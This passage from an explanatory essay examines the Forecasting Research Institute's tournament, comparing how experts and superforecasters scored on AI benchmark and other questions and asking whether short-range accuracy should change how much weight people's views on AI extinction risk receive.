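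The people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. The believers also overestimated how much AI risk other participants would forecast.

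Another explanation fits the pattern equally well. Two people can expect the same AI systems in 2025 but disagree about what a superintelligence would do in 2060, as Yudkowsky's claim about endpoints implies. Under either explanation, near-term questions on which both sides agree cannot show which side to trust.

### Accuracy three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome on four measures of AI progress. The first three are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last column shows the experts' relative log score against the superforecasters.

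| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 bits |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The experts' total advantage is 6 bits, which would mean odds of 64 to 1 if the four questions were independent. They were not, because faster progress in AI raised all four results together.

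The Olympiad figures also make Yudkowsky's bet look better. Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' forecast, though it had looked unusually sceptical next to the betting market. If the terms were similar enough to compare, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.9 bits better than the experts' forecast and 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters'.

On other subjects, optimism made the experts' forecasts less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also made larger overestimates than superforecasters of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so someone who had seen only the AI results would have wrongly concluded that experts forecast better overall.

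Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals did not beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This supports Garfinkel's suggestion to rely on the average view of informed people, though a median cannot correct an error that most of them share, such as expecting slow progress in AI.

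The most important result for deference is that accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Giving them extra weight would have left a reader with much the same view of extinction risk as weighting everyone equally.

### What short-range scores can support

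Good short-range forecasters may still be better at long-range questions, despite this result. Nobody knows yet who was right about 2100, so the tournament can compare people's short-range accuracy only with their beliefs about the distant future. The accurate forecasters could be better judges of that future and still disagree with each other. With 169 people, the margin of error for a correlation is also about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship could go undetected. Many of the questions also concerned rare events or slow trends, on which it is hard to be much more accurate than other forecasters.

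Still, a short-range score gives a reader little reason to make a large change to the weight they give someone's views on extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly calls it an open problem to extend track-record weighting to long-range questions. It seems reasonable to start with equal weights for several informed people and adjust a weight only modestly for such a score, perhaps by a quarter. If doubling or halving one person's weight doesn't change the decision, the weight doesn't need to be more exact.

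Short-range scores are much more useful for questions of the same kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which both AI experts and superforecasters at first badly underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. This is a good reason to prefer the experts on next year's benchmarks. Adjusting forecasts by a fixed amount would still be risky, because errors vary between benchmarks. In the survey on 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

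Researchers are looking for better early evidence about long-range judgement. In one method, people predict each other's forecasts. Participants in the tournament who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But predicting other people's forecasts is a different skill from predicting events, and may be easier for people whose own views are typical.

A more promising approach is to look for near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They searched for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. A forecaster's score on such questions would be a better guide to whom to trust than a score on hydrogen prices, because the answers bear directly on the disagreement.

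The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will gain 3.2 bits over the superforecasters, and if he hasn't, they will lose 0.1 bits. The 2030 results will also show whether the people who forecast well over three years still do so over eight.
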